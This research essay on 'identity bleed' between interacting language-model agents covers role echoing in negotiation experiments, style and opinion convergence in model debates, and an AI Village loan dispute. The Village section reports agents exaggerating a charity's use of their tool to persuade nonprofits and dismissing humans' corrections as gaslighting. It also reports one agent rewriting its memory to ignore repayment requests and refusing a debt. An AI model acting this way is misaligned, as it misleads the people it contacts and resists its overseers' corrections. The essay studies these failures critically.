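A customer agent that offers to help with a booking sounds like the hotel agent, but it also sounds like an ordinary AI assistant. Developers train models to serve users, which is much like a hotel agent's job. The customer agent may therefore be going back to its trained habits rather than taking over its partner's role.

There is good evidence that language models take over the other party's role. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports that assistant models told to play a human user, a common way to test chatbots without paying people, reverted to the assistant's role in 20% to 60% of conversations. Models that the researchers had trained specifically to write the user's side kept to it in 91% to 98%. In September 2026, *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* analyzed models' internal activity when they played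 a user.

In the Salesforce experiment, customers echoed more often than sellers in all three kinds of sale. If agents simply drifted toward whoever they were talking to, sellers should have echoed about as often as customers. Part of the difference may come from the choice of seller models, which the researchers describe as strong models with low rates of echoing. But GPT-4o was one of those models, and it echoed in 58% of car sales when it played the customer.

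Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a customer, reasoned in its chain of thought that "the user wants me to book a hotel room" and planned to report the details back to the user. Its system prompt said that it was booking for a human, but the only other party in the conversation was the hotel. If the harness entered the hotel's messages as user text, the model may have mistaken the hotel for its client. This would also explain why another customer told the hotel, "I've saved that offer for you." That customer did have a tool for saving offers, so it was doing its own job but thought it was doing it for the wrong party.

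That reading does not explain the customer that welcomed its partner to the Business Center Hotel, since no assistant would say this by default. Shekkizhar and colleagues probably count both kinds of case as echoing, and they do not report separate rates. The rate of identity bleed must therefore be lower than their headline figures, though nobody has measured how much lower. A study could test this by giving the partner a role that is nothing like an assistant's, such as a rude or unhelpful seller, and checking whether the customer also became rude or unhelpful.

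### Stating the role and repeating it

The remedy that worked best in the Salesforce experiment was to make each agent state its role whenever it spoke. The harness required every reply to have a "role" field, in which the agent briefly described its identity, and a second field for its message. The harness passed only the message to the other agent.

With this format, echoing fell to about 9% in the GPT and Claude Sonnet models the researchers tested. Each model stated its role, such as a customer looking for a room, just before writing its message, which may have reminded it of that role when it mattered most. The 9% is not directly comparable with the average of over 30% for the whole experiment, because the researchers left out the Gemini 2.5 models, which had problems combining this format with tool use. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest echoing rates, so the remaining models started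 from a lower average.

The team also tried reminding each agent of its identity every few turns, which made matters worse. Their software edited the conversation history, adding the heading "Internal reassertion of my identity instruction" and a restatement of the agent's identity to the end of the agent's most recent message. The history now showed the agent ending a message this way, and it began ending new messages the same way. One customer agent confirmed the booking as if it were the hotel, asked whether it could help with anything else, and then added the heading and "You are a customer agent."

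This failure involved one particular way of repeating an identity. Li and colleagues inserted the system prompt before the user's messages, where nothing suggested it was part of the model's own writing, and their agents followed their prompts better as a result. The models and tasks were different, so the comparison is loose. Still, the placement of the reminder seems more likely to have caused the failure than the repetition.

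### Labels that say "self" and "partner"

Luo and Laban published the closest thing to a follow-up, *SPASM*, in April 2026. They were generating artificial conversations for research and needed agents that stayed in character. One agent, the client, had a detailed persona with an age, a job, a city, a mood and a problem to discuss. The other agent responded to the client. They ran every pairing of GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus, and used the Salesforce team's definition of echoing.

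The researchers compared two ways to present the conversation to the client. In one, the client received a transcript with fixed role labels, which did not necessarily match its own point of view. In the other, the harness relabelled the transcript for each agent, marking that agent's messages "self" and the other agent's "partner". The personas, the models, and the wording and order of the messages stayed the same.

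With the fixed labels, human readers found echoing in 9% to 82% of sampled conversations, depending on the pairing. Rates were highest when GPT-4o-mini played the client, at 57% to 82%. With the relabelled transcripts, the readers found no echoing in any pairing.

Relabelling was the only remedy in these studies that removed echoing completely, which confirms that a harness with the wrong speaker labels can produce a high rate of echoing by itself. It is less clear that relabelling would have helped in the Salesforce experiment, where each agent already had its own version of the history and the code for the identity refresh picked out the agent's own messages by their "assistant" role. Those agents apparently had the information about who had said what, and many of them echoed anyway. The task was also different. Luo and Laban had both agents talk like ordinary people and told the responder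 not to give advice, so the client had less of an assistant's manner to pick up.

Their results also suggest that automated judges may overreport echoing. Their judge model, Qwen-max, reported it in 3% to 24% of the relabelled conversations, where people found none. GPT-4o did better in the Salesforce team's human check, but an error rate of a few percent could account for much of the echoing attributed to GPT-5.

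Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Salesforce negotiations with models released in 2026. The models in that experiment date from 2024 and 2025, and those Luo and Laban tested are no newer. GPT-5's low rates suggest newer models may do better, but Gemini 2.5 Flash came out in the same year and had the highest rates of any model tested.

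## Debates in which one model's manner and opinions move toward another's

The customer agent changed roles at a particular message, when it welcomed its partner to the Business Center Hotel, but a model's manner usually changes gradually. A model may flatter its partner a little more in each reply, or write longer sentences, without any single reply being wrong. Counting slips is therefore not enough, and researchers have to measure how far the model's writing has moved.

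### Drift with and without a different partner

Frisch and Giulianelli (2024), in *LLM Agents in Interaction*, gave each copy of GPT-3.5-turbo one of two personalities. "Creative" agents were extroverted, agreeable and open to experience, while "analytical" agents were introverted, antagonistic and closed to experience. Each agent wrote a personal story, and software counted words from 62 categories, such as pronouns and words for positive emotions. A simple classifier used these counts to identify the writer's personality with 98.5% accuracy. When agents wrote a story after reading one by an agent of the other type, the classifier's accuracy fell to 66.15%, where guessing would give about 50%.

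The creative agents moved further than the analytical ones and used more words for sadness and other negative emotions. Frisch and Giulianelli suggest that the analytical agents moved less because they were prompted to be closed to experience. But each agent read only one story and wrote only one, and a story written in response to a sad one will contain sad words whatever the writer's personality.

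On personality questionnaires, analytical agents gave answers closer to the creative profile after the shared writing task, but their answers moved even further toward it after they wrote a story alone. Without that solo baseline, the shift after the shared task would look like a partner's influence.

A model can also drift when its partner is a copy of itself. In *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024) had each of nine models talk with a copy of itself about 36 personal questions that psychologists had used to study how people become close, on subjects such as friendship and regret. The agents filled in psychological questionnaires after the 12th, 24th and 36th questions. Of 40 questionnaire scores, 23 showed no significant change for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 6 for the 70B version, 7 for the 405B version and 5 for GPT-4o. The researchers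 concluded that larger models drift more.

The larger models often invented personal histories, which then became part of the conversation and could influence later answers. Smaller models were more likely to reply that they were an AI and had no such experiences, which partly explains their stability. Assigning a persona did not reliably improve stability. With a persona, GPT-4o kept 2 or 6 scores stable, depending on the type of persona, and Llama 405B kept 10 or 16.

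None of this drift shows that a model took on a different model's manner, because no different model was present. A study of two models in conversation has to compare each model's behavior with how it would have behaved without the other.

### Debates with a copy and debates with another model

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 topics, including the death penalty, school uniforms and Pokémon Go. In the system prompt, they told each agent that it was in an online discussion forum and "intrinsically" believed a certain viewpoint, with one agent supporting the proposal and the other opposing it. Each debate began with a neutral message introducing the topic and ran for 20 turns.

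The self-play debates show where a model ends up on a topic when no other model is involved. In the mixed-play debates, the agents ran on different models with the same instructions. The prompt did not tell an agent which model it was debating.

The main comparison includes seven models: GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano and a Qwen 3.5 model from Alibaba. Most are small and cheap. The researchers also ran the larger Claude Opus 4.5, but their budget limited those runs to ten turns of self-play. The experiment therefore gives no evidence about how a developer's largest model behaves when paired with a different model.

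### Turning a message into a point

The researchers first converted every message into an embedding, here a list of 384 numbers that a separate program computes from the text. Texts with similar content get similar lists. The numbers in each list can be treated as the coordinates of a point in 384-dimensional space.

The embeddings of two messages about school uniforms would be close together mainly because the messages share a topic. To reduce this effect, Ko and Geiping averaged all the embeddings for a topic and subtracted that average from each one. The resulting embeddings reflect how a message differs from others on the same topic, which may include its tone, format and arguments.

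They then took the final message of each debate as the endpoint. For models A and B on one topic, call their self-play endpoints s_A and s_B, and their endpoints after debating each other m_A and m_B. The partnerward pull on A measures how far A has moved from s_A along the straight line toward s_B:

pull on A = (m_A − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / |s_B − s_A|²

The dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products, and the vertical bars mean length. A pull of 0 means A did not move along the line, and 1 means it moved as far along the line as its partner's self-play endpoint. A negative pull means it moved away from that endpoint.

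Dominance compares the two models' movements:

dominance of A over B = pull on B − pull on A

Pair contraction measures how much closer together the two models finished than they did in self-play:

contraction = 1 − |m_A − m_B| / |s_A − s_B|

The researchers also measured off-axis drift, which is how far a model ended to the side of the line, divided by the distance between the two self-play endpoints.

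These quantities are easier to see in two dimensions. The following points are invented:

| | Self-play endpoint | Endpoint after debating the other |
|---|---|---|
| Otto | (0, 0) | (6, 3) |
| Juniper | (10, 0) | (9, −1) |

The self-play endpoints are 10 units apart. Otto moved 6 units toward Juniper's endpoint, so the pull on Otto is 0.6. Juniper moved 1 unit toward Otto's, so the pull on Juniper is 0.1, and Juniper's dominance over Otto is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. The new endpoints differ by 3 units along the line between the self-play endpoints and 4 units perpendicular to it, so they are 5 units apart, a contraction of 50%. Otto finished 3 units to the side of the line, for an off-axis drift of 0.3.

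If Otto had finished at (6, 8) instead, the pull and the dominance would be the same, but the endpoints would be about 9.5 units apart and contraction would be only 5%. So one model can clearly dominate another on this measure even when the two end up almost as far apart as they started.

### How far the models moved

Across the pairs, endpoints were 23.6% closer on average in mixed-play than in self-play. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano converged the most, ending 68.0% closer. Grok and Gemini ended 1.3% further apart, a difference too small to distinguish from no change.

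The average pull varied widely by model. The last column shows how much each model's self-play endpoints varied across topics.

| Model | Average pull | Partners tested | Spread of self-play endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.665 | 1 | 0.384 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.588 | 5 | 0.375 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.540 | 5 | 0.072 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.517 | 5 | 0.312 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.442 | 6 | 0.143 |
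| Qwen 3.5 | 0.357 | 5 | 0.138 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 | 5 | 0.300 |

Ko and Geiping describe GPT-4.1 nano as especially malleable, but they paired it only with GPT-4o mini, another small OpenAI model. Its score may reflect that pairing as much as the model itself.

The result for Claude Haiku is based on more partners. Its dominance was 0.538 over Nemotron, 0.507 over GPT-4o mini, 0.484 over Gemini and 0.263 over Grok. Its lead over Qwen, 0.042, could easily be due to chance. The Nemotron debates resemble the second version of the Otto example. Nemotron moved far in Haiku's direction, but contraction was only 4.0%, so the two models' final messages were nearly as different as in self-play.

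Even a model that ignored its partner would probably show some pull, because two runs of the same debate rarely end with the same message. If a self-play run happens to end unusually far from the partner's endpoint, the next run will probably end closer to it, and the formula counts the difference as pull. This effect is larger for models whose endings vary more. GPT-4.1 nano and Nemotron have the widest spread across topics and the highest pull, so their scores may be inflated. But random variation can't explain the whole ranking. Haiku's endings vary about as much as Grok's, yet the pull on Haiku is only half as large. Gemini has the third-highest pull even though its endings vary least. Putting a second self-play run through the same formula in place of the mixed-play debate could give an estimate of how much of the pull comes from random variation.

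Contraction has a different weakness. Both mixed-play endpoints come from the same conversation, while the self-play endpoints come from two separate ones. If a debate about phones in schools turns to emergency calls, both final messages may be about emergency calls, and subtracting the average for the phone topic will not remove this similarity. The models would then look more alike even if their manner had not changed.

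Off-axis drift averaged 0.817, so models typically ended well to the side of the line between the two self-play endpoints and did not simply meet somewhere along it. This is little evidence that a pair produces a new manner that neither model has alone. When Ko and Geiping replaced each mixed-play endpoint with the same model's self-play endpoint from another topic, drift still averaged 0.752. Most of the sideways movement is therefore no larger than the ordinary difference between topics.

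### Whether the models stayed distinguishable

Ko and Geiping argue that each model's self-play debates settle into their own region, which they call an attractor-like basin. They support this with a score that divides the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the model's own endpoints. Ko and Geiping treat any value above 1 as a sign of separation, and every model scored between 1.50 and 4.08.

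But this score cannot fall below 1, even when the two groups of points have the same centre. It is the average squared distance between the groups divided by the first group's spread, and that average equals the first group's spread, plus the second's, plus the squared distance between their centres.

A better test of separation is the silhouette score, which compares a point's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group. It runs from −1 to 1, and values near 0 mean that groups overlap. Grouping self-play endpoints by model gave 0.066, and random labels scored that high less than once in a thousand tries. The models' endpoints therefore differ reliably but overlap considerably.

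The models also converged only partly, with the distance between them shrinking by 23.6% on average. Nobody asked the models for their names during these debates, so the experiment cannot show whether any of them became confused about its identity. A Nemotron agent that writes more like Haiku might still identify itself correctly if asked.

The results depend partly on the method. The pairs showed broadly the same pattern of convergence with a different embedding program, which produces 768 numbers per message, but the order of averaging mattered more. If the researchers had averaged each model's endpoints over all the topics before comparing them, contraction would have been 44.0%, and the apparently dominant model would have changed in 7 of 17 comparisons. Their main analysis compares the models topic by topic, which is more cautious and fairer because averaging first hides much of the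 variation.

Some evidence of convergence also comes from methods that do not depend on embeddings. In *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025) prompted two models to start a conversation with different writing styles. The models' sentence structures became more similar as they talked. This supports the idea that models converge in form as well as subject matter, though the researchers describe the adaptation as "at least" rudimentary.

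### Comments on the conversation, and compliments

Coordinates do not show what changed in the writing, so Ko and Geiping had another model, GPT-OSS-20B, score each message for traits such as agreement, flattery and meta-commentary (remarks about the conversation itself). To measure a model's influence, they subtracted each partner's average score in self-play from its average in debates with that model, then averaged the differences over all partners.

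The self-play baseline is important because debates generally became friendlier over time. On a scale from −1 to 1, agreement rose from 0.279 in the early turns to 0.688 in the late ones. Without the baseline, this trend could be mistaken for the influence of one polite partner.

Claude Haiku made by far the most remarks about the conversation itself, scoring 0.331 for meta-commentary in self-play, compared with 0.116 for Qwen. Partners' meta-commentary scores rose by an average of 0.151 when they debated Haiku, and by no more than 0.035 with any other model. Flattery spread mainly from three other models. Partners' flattery scores rose by 0.116 with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, 0.097 with Qwen and 0.080 with GPT-4o mini. The Gemini model is listed as 2.5 Flash Lite in the trait results but as 2.5 Flash in the results on movement, so the two sets of Gemini figures may not describe the same model.

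Influence could also make partners less agreeable. Grok lowered its partners' agreement by 0.278, and Nemotron raised its partners' assertiveness by 0.244.

In one debate about banning phones in schools, Haiku observed that it and Gemini had moved from debating to solving problems together. It asked whether they had tested their consensus or were just reinforcing it. Gemini called this "a critical metacognitive insight" and also began to comment on the conversation itself. Later, Haiku described a pattern in which Gemini stated a position, Haiku complicated it, and Gemini incorporated the complication in more abstract terms. Gemini agreed that this was happening.

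This is weaker evidence of identity bleed than it appears from the scores. A relevant reply to a remark about the conversation will usually be about the conversation too, so Gemini's score would rise even if it were only responding to Haiku. Stronger evidence would be Gemini starting to make such remarks unprompted, or continuing to make them after someone else replaced Haiku, but the scores don't distinguish these cases from ordinary replies.

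In a debate about school uniforms, Gemini praised GPT-4o mini's thoughtfulness, and GPT-4o mini thanked it and praised it in return. By the later turns, they had stopped arguing and were mostly exchanging compliments. Thanking someone for a compliment is ordinary politeness, but the same phrases of praise repeated turn after turn look more like a shared habit than a response to what the other model just wrote.

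Some changes are harder to explain as direct replies. In selected pairs, Haiku's partners used more boldface than in self-play, which a polite answer doesn't require. They also used more language that ends conversations and referred more often to their role as an AI. The last change comes closest to a change in self-concept, since the system prompt had cast them as discussion forum members with certain beliefs. But the partners were AI models, so Haiku may have prompted them to return to their default identities rather than adopt anything specific to Haiku.

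All the trait scores rely on GPT-OSS-20B, and Ko and Geiping report no comparison with human ratings. Luo and Laban's judge model found echoing where human readers found none, which is a reason to be careful with small differences here. Haiku's effect on meta-commentary is large enough to be credible, especially since the published conversations also show it.

### Opinions that softened, reversed or held

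After each turn, the researchers also showed the agents the whole conversation so far and asked how much they currently agreed with six statements about the topic, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The agents gave very similar answers when asked how correct the statements were instead of whether they agreed with them.

In self-play debates without assigned sides, models settled on different levels of support for the proposals. Grok was more supportive, and Claude Haiku stayed below the midpoint of 3.

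When the researchers assigned sides and paired different models, Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to soften their positions, whichever side they were on. In some cases, GPT agents that began as opponents became more supportive. Grok held a strongly supportive position throughout.

The softening may come from a model returning to a moderate default view as its assigned role weakens, rather than from its partner's influence. The agents in Li and colleagues' experiment similarly stopped following their prompts over time. In a debate between opposite sides, a return to the middle would also move the model toward the other agent's view. The GPT agents that changed sides may likewise have been moving toward GPT's usual position. To separate these explanations, researchers could compare an agent's stance on each topic in mixed-play with its stance in self-play from the same assigned side.

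Two agents can come to write alike and still disagree. Ko and Geiping note that in Grok's debates, the agents' messages could become similar in embedding space while their stances stayed apart.

The agents were assigned sides, which limits what the experiment shows about ordinary group chats. The researchers also tried a version with two neutral participants, but only in self-play. Models still separated into different regions, so the debate roles did not create the differences between them. We do not know whether Haiku would have had as much influence on a partner with no position to defend.

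### Did the models recognise their partners?

A model might change its manner on purpose because it has identified its partner, as a person might speak more formally to a judge. On this reading, the model still has a firm idea of itself.

In *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied whether models can identify the model they are interacting with, an ability they call interlocutor awareness. In their main test, a model read another model's answer to a task, such as a maths problem or a news summary, and then had to name the writer's model family (GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Llama or Mistral) or say that it could not tell.

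The models seemed good at recognising text from their own families, with many identifying over 90% of it correctly, but they did much worse with text from other families. Accuracy averaged 33.8% when the model that wrote the text was released before the training data of the model reading it ended, so that its text could have been in that data. Otherwise, accuracy averaged 14.9%, no better than picking one of the six options at random.

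Models may not recognise even their own families as well as they appear to. In one check, GPT models had an F1 score of 0.34 for recognising GPT texts and 0.02 or less for every other family. F1 combines the share of a family's texts that a model identifies with how often it is right when it names that family. With five equally common families, a model that always answered "GPT" would score about 0.33 for GPT texts, so the GPT models may have been naming their own family by default. Claude models did seem to tell some families apart. They scored 0.42 for Claude, 0.41 for GPT and 0.26 for Mistral, but close to zero for DeepSeek and Llama.

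Choi, Yang and colleagues also tested whether models adapt to a partner, but they told the models who the partner was. In one task, a model wrote explanations to help another solve maths problems. When the explainer knew which model it was helping, weaker solvers' accuracy rose by up to 10%, while stronger solvers' accuracy barely changed. In another task, a judge model generally preferred answers from models that knew which model was judging, but DeepSeek did worse when it knew it would judge its own answers.

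Models can use a partner's name when they have it, but this does not show that they can work out who the partner is during a debate. The prompts in Ko and Geiping's experiment did not name the partner, and in at least one pairing a model could hardly have recognised its partner's style. GPT-4o mini's training data ends in October 2023, about two years before Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5, so it could not have included text from Haiku. Haiku still dominated GPT-4o mini by 0.507. GPT-4o mini might have recognised a general resemblance to earlier Claude models, but nothing in the experiment suggests that it needed to.

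A model can also adapt its style without identifying the other speaker. People tend to adjust their language to the person they are talking to, which linguists call accommodation. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) examines whether people and language models move toward each other's style in conversation. A model could do this by following the style of the messages in its context, whoever wrote them. This would fit the results of Kandra and colleagues, and it would still be a mild form of bleed in manner.

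Researchers could separate recognition from accommodation by giving a model a false name for its partner. They might tell GPT-4o mini that it was debating Grok while Haiku wrote the messages. If GPT-4o mini still began to comment on the conversation, the text would be driving the change, but if it became more combative instead, the name would be driving it.

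## A story invented by one agent and adopted by the others in the AI Village

In Ko and Geiping's debates, the models mostly picked up each other's style. Agents that work together for weeks can also adopt one another's account of events and act on it. In August 2026, several agents in the AI Village began treating requests to repay a loan as an organised attack. One of them found messages it had sent the day before and concluded that someone had impersonated it.

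This is a single episode, and most of the evidence comes from one outside observer. But the agents' messages and recorded reasoning are public, so it is better documented than the case of the Discord bot that called itself m900.

### Agents with separate goals and short memories

AI Digest, a charitable project that tracks what AI systems can do, has run the AI Village since April 2025. The agents run on models from several companies. Each has its own computer and email account, and they talk in a group chat. In the loop Binksmith describes in *How the AI Village works*, the Village's server sends the model a prompt, and the model chooses one action, such as a click or a chat message. The server carries out the action and sends back a new prompt with the latest screenshot.

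The prompt contains a description of the agent's situation, the agent's own memory file, and recent events, including other agents' messages. After about every 40 actions, the software encourages the agent to write down what it wants to keep, then starts a new session. Anything the agent leaves out of its notes disappears from its input. When the memory file grows too long, the agent has to shorten it. The agent can also ask about an earlier period, and another model answers from the chat transcript.

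Kozobarich followed the Village as an outside observer and found, in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, that these notes tend to preserve conclusions but lose the doubts that went with them. An agent may read that it settled a question yesterday and have no record of how it did so or how sure it was.

On 6 July 2026, the organisers gave each agent a separate goal in its system prompt. AI Digest's *Each agent* (2026) counts 22 agents with 22 goals, all in one chat room. Three of them matter here:

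- Claude Opus 4.6 had to maximise its mana, the currency of the prediction market site Manifold, according to AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.6*.
- GLM-5.2, from the developer Z.ai, had to maximise "AI wellbeing in the world", according to AI Digest's *GLM-5.2*.
- Claude Opus 4.5 had to win subscribers for a newsletter on Substack, according to AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.5*.

### The loan and the "pressure campaign"

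Opus 4.6 had borrowed 5,000 mana (Ṁ5,000) from the Manifold user Bayesian, and Opus 4.5 had relayed the arrangement. Opus 4.6 had bet on the tennis player Jannik Sinner, then realised that it had hallucinated two of his Grand Slam titles. The day before the loan was due, it had no easy way to turn its bets into mana.

*When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, by floomf2653, has the fullest account of what followed. It is a reply to a draft post that three of the agents had written about the incident. Times are in Pacific Time.

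| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 August, 11:51 am | Opus 4.6 considers selling its Sinner bets at a loss to meet the deadline. |
| About 1:55 pm | Opus 4.5 tells aydi, crthpl and a third Manifold user that Opus 4.6 is selling, and asks them to send money. Someone then breaks into Opus 4.6's Manifold account and sends most of its mana away. |
| 2:24 pm | Through Opus 4.5, crthpl asks Opus 4.6 to send all its mana to Bayesian. Opus 4.5 repeats this in the group chat and to aydi. Opus 4.6 refuses to act on a relayed message. |
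| 3:16 pm | GLM-5.2 labels a repeat of crthpl's request "Pattern 14 Instance #58". |
| 3:24 pm | GLM-5.2 warns the chat of a "coordinated 3-party pressure campaign". |
| 3:57 pm | Opus 4.6 rewrites a line of its memory to tell itself to ignore pressure over the loan. |
| 7 August, 9:42 am | Opus 4.5 finds its own messages to aydi and suspects a hack. |
| 12:07 pm | Opus 4.6 says it will not repay Bayesian, even if someone gives it the full amount. |

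floomf2653 had followed the Village for only several days and warns that the times are approximate. One passage gives the date as 5 August, though its links lead to recordings from the 6th. The links make the quotations checkable, so they are the most reliable part of the account. Its claims about why the agents acted as they did are the observer's interpretation.

The break-in was real. According to AI Digest, someone had taken Opus 4.6's access token from a file that any user of the system could read. Ṁ1,765 disappeared and later came back. floomf2653 reports that the break-in turned out to be "white hat" hacking, done to expose a weakness. The agents did not know this on the afternoon of 6 August, and they had good reason to be suspicious of anyone who asked them to move money.

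After the break-in, GLM-5.2 started to monitor the messages on Opus 4.6's public Manifold page. In its 3:24 warning, it described three people as part of one campaign, with crthpl as the intermediary, Bayesian as a creditor using the word "scam", and another user adding social pressure. It asked the other agents to be careful about relaying crthpl's demands. But a lender who wants money back just before the deadline is not necessarily attacking anyone, and neither are other people who say the borrower should pay. floomf2653 accepts that some of the messages were hostile but argues that GLM-5.2 failed to distinguish hostile pressure from neutral or well-meant pressure.

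How the agents described the payments suggests that the story shaped how they read the evidence. Manifold charges Ṁ10 to send a message, so dozens of people who told Opus 4.6 to repay the loan also gave it Ṁ10 each. One user sent Ṁ5,000 and asked Opus 4.6 to put it toward the debt. At the time, the agents classed these messages as part of the campaign, but their draft post, as floomf2653 quotes it, describes the payments as the community spontaneously restoring Opus 4.6's balance.

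AI Digest's pages contain both versions. Its timeline refers to spontaneous donations, and its page on Opus 4.6 describes a "pressure campaign of impersonators". Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote both summaries, and AI Digest warns that they may contain inaccuracies. The model probably worked from the agents' messages, in which case it was repeating their story, not independently confirming it.

It is less certain that GLM-5.2 invented the category. floomf2653 treats Pattern 14 as GLM-5.2's, but first mentions it at its 58th instance and does not describe the earlier ones. By November, GLM-5.2 had published more than 81,000 numbered "patterns" about AI wellbeing, mostly by turning individual research papers into one pattern each, according to AI Digest. Pattern 14 may not belong to that series.

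### Opus 4.5 finds messages it does not recognise

On the morning of 7 August, aydi offered to "backfill" the missing mana and pay the interest on the loan. Opus 4.5 thought this looked like "another Pattern 14 social engineering attempt". It then read its own side of the conversation, including the request to send everything to Bayesian, and thought, "I don't remember sending those specific messages." It wondered whether someone had hacked it. The agents later listed the event in their draft post as an impersonation, Instance 66 of Pattern 14.

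floomf2653 traces the confusion to an omission the previous afternoon. Opus 4.5 had passed crthpl's request to aydi. When Opus 4.6 refused, Opus 4.5 told crthpl and the third user to contact Opus 4.6 directly, but it did not tell aydi. The conversation with aydi therefore still showed Opus 4.5 making the very demand that the agents had since agreed to resist.

Opus 4.5 had probably lost the original context by then. It averages 118 actions an hour, according to AI Digest, and the Village runs from nine to five. If it consolidated every 40 actions, it would have started a new session nine or ten times between sending the messages and finding them again. Nothing about the messages would have remained in its input unless it had written a note.

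Opus 4.5 found the messages while reading a conversation on Substack's website, where no assistant role marked the ones it had written. The only sign of authorship was the account name, which an intruder's messages would also have carried. Opus 4.5 had also told people the day before that someone had hacked Opus 4.6. Its suspicion was reasonable at first, but it could have checked. It had repeated crthpl's request in the group chat, so a search of the transcript should have found it.

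An agent that doesn't remember writing a message may rely on a shared story to decide who wrote it. If Opus 4.5 recorded in its notes that the agents were resisting a campaign to extract mana, a message from its own account asking for mana would seem out of character, and so look like the work of an impersonator. Without the story, Opus 4.5 might have assumed that it had forgotten writing the message. A note such as "passed crthpl's request to aydi" would have told it that the message was its own.

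This step is an inference, because floomf2653 does not reproduce Opus 4.5's memory file from that morning. AI Digest explains the alarm more simply, as "probably a hallucination from missing context", and says that Opus 4.5 later learned this. Missing context explains why it did not recognise the messages, but not why it settled on impersonation. The break-in alone could explain that. The best evidence that the category contributed is that Opus 4.5 had classed aydi's offer as Pattern 14 before it looked at its own messages.

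GLM-5.2 then accepted the alarm as correct. The category had helped Opus 4.5 reach its conclusion, and the conclusion now counted as another instance of the category. Kozobarich describes a similar case of circular reasoning from *Agents of Chaos*, in which two agents relied on the same possibly compromised sign of identity and treated their agreement as a second check.

The agents in the Village did not always accept such alarms. floomf2653 notes that when Gemini 2.5 Pro had trouble with its computer's interface and came to believe it was under threat, the other agents treated the belief as a problem and tried to help. Opus 4.5 got no such help, perhaps because its alarm fitted what GLM-5.2 already believed.

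### Why Opus 4.6 refused to pay

On the morning of 6 August, Opus 4.6 was considering taking a loss to repay the loan. About a day later, it refused to repay even with someone else's money. floomf2653 dates the change to 3:57 pm, when Opus 4.6 replaced "IGNORE ALL SPAM" in its memory with "IGNORE ALL PRESSURE from loan campaign".

The wording closely follows GLM-5.2's warning of 33 minutes earlier, so Opus 4.6 very probably took the category from it. The edit stayed in Opus 4.6's memory, which was part of every later prompt, so Opus 4.6 received each new message about the loan, however reasonable, alongside an instruction to ignore pressure about the loan.

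An agent can adopt the category without adopting GLM-5.2's view that an AI should refuse pressure. Opus 4.6 had already refused crthpl's request at 2:24 pm, before the first warning that floomf2653 quotes, and GLM-5.2 congratulated it for having "held the line". That first refusal was about verification, and Opus 4.6 said that crthpl should email it directly. By 3:24 pm, Opus 4.6 had sent Ṁ100 toward the debt, so it had not yet ruled out repayment.

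When the agent did rule out sending Ṁ5,150, it gave another reason, saying this "would gut my balance and directly contradict my goal". An agent told to maximise its mana has a motive to keep borrowed mana, whatever anyone calls the lender. The goal may explain the refusal better than any value learned from GLM-5.2.

The goal cannot be the whole explanation, because Opus 4.6 had the same goal on the morning when it was thinking about how to pay. Its argument was also poor, because if aydi had given it the full amount and it had passed that on, its balance would have ended where it began. It may have decided to refuse first and found the reason afterwards. The break-in, GLM-5.2's warnings and the change in the amount at stake all came within the same day, and one run of events is not enough to separate their effects.

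Opus 4.5's stance toward the refusal also seems to have changed. It had relayed the request for payment on 6 August, but later published a Substack post about Opus 4.6 saying no under public pressure. It may have picked up the value it placed on refusing from GLM-5.2. But Opus 4.5 also needed subscribers, and may have chosen the subject because an AI resisting public pressure makes a good newsletter story.

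The record is therefore much stronger evidence that a category spread between the agents than that a value did. Opus 4.5 used GLM-5.2's label in its own reasoning, and Opus 4.6 wrote a close paraphrase of the warning into its memory. But both agents had their own reasons to welcome the refusal.

Only Opus 4.5 changed its account of itself, and only about what it had done. Nothing in the record suggests that it was confused about its name or its job. In most of the earlier cases of identity bleed, a model claimed something that belonged to another participant, whereas Opus 4.5 rejected something of its own. Perhaps it had taken the group's account of the dispute as its own history, and the messages contradicted that account. This would mean that a shared story had bled into the model's account of itself, but the explanation depends on what Opus 4.5's memory probably said.

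Someone could test this by giving the same model the same Substack conversation with three versions of the memory file: one that mentions Pattern 14, one that mentions only the break-in, and one that mentions neither. Binksmith announced that AI Digest has released more than a year of Village transcripts to researchers, and a release that covered August 2026 would provide most of the material.

### Other inventions that became Village history

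Kozobarich describes an incident before the loan dispute in which Village agents hallucinated a document and spent a day looking for it. When the humans told them that it did not exist, the agents took this as gaslighting. Their logs recorded a long search, but this was not evidence that the document existed. A second copy of Opus 4.5, which ran in different software, later wrote in a history of the Village that the agents "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements".

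This is stronger evidence of shared lore than the loan dispute, because no real break-in complicates it. But Kozobarich does not say which agent first mentioned the document, so we can't tell from this case how the belief spread.

Another invention can be traced to a rejection from the charity Heifer International. During a project on global poverty, the agents had built a website to check people's eligibility for benefits and offered it to nonprofits. Heifer's reply was polite and probably automated, but the agents recorded it as "social proof" that the tool was useful, and wrote into memory that future outreach should mention it. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that Heifer's teams used the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people and had cut manual screening time by 90%. The agents had a reason to exaggerate because they were trying to persuade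 nonprofits, just as Opus 4.6 had a reason to believe in a campaign because of the loan.

Agents can also invent things when they are suspicious of each other. In one Village project, the agents built a role-playing game together while secretly rolling a die each day. An agent that rolled a one had to hide a reference to an egg in the game's code. DeepSeek-V3.2 examined some badly indented code by GPT-5, converted the irregular spaces into the letters E and G, and read the resulting string, EGGEEEGEEGGEEG, as a possible hidden egg. The agents voted GPT-5 out. They may have had other reasons, and the project's rules rewarded suspicion, so the vote does not show that they all accepted DeepSeek-V3.2's reading.

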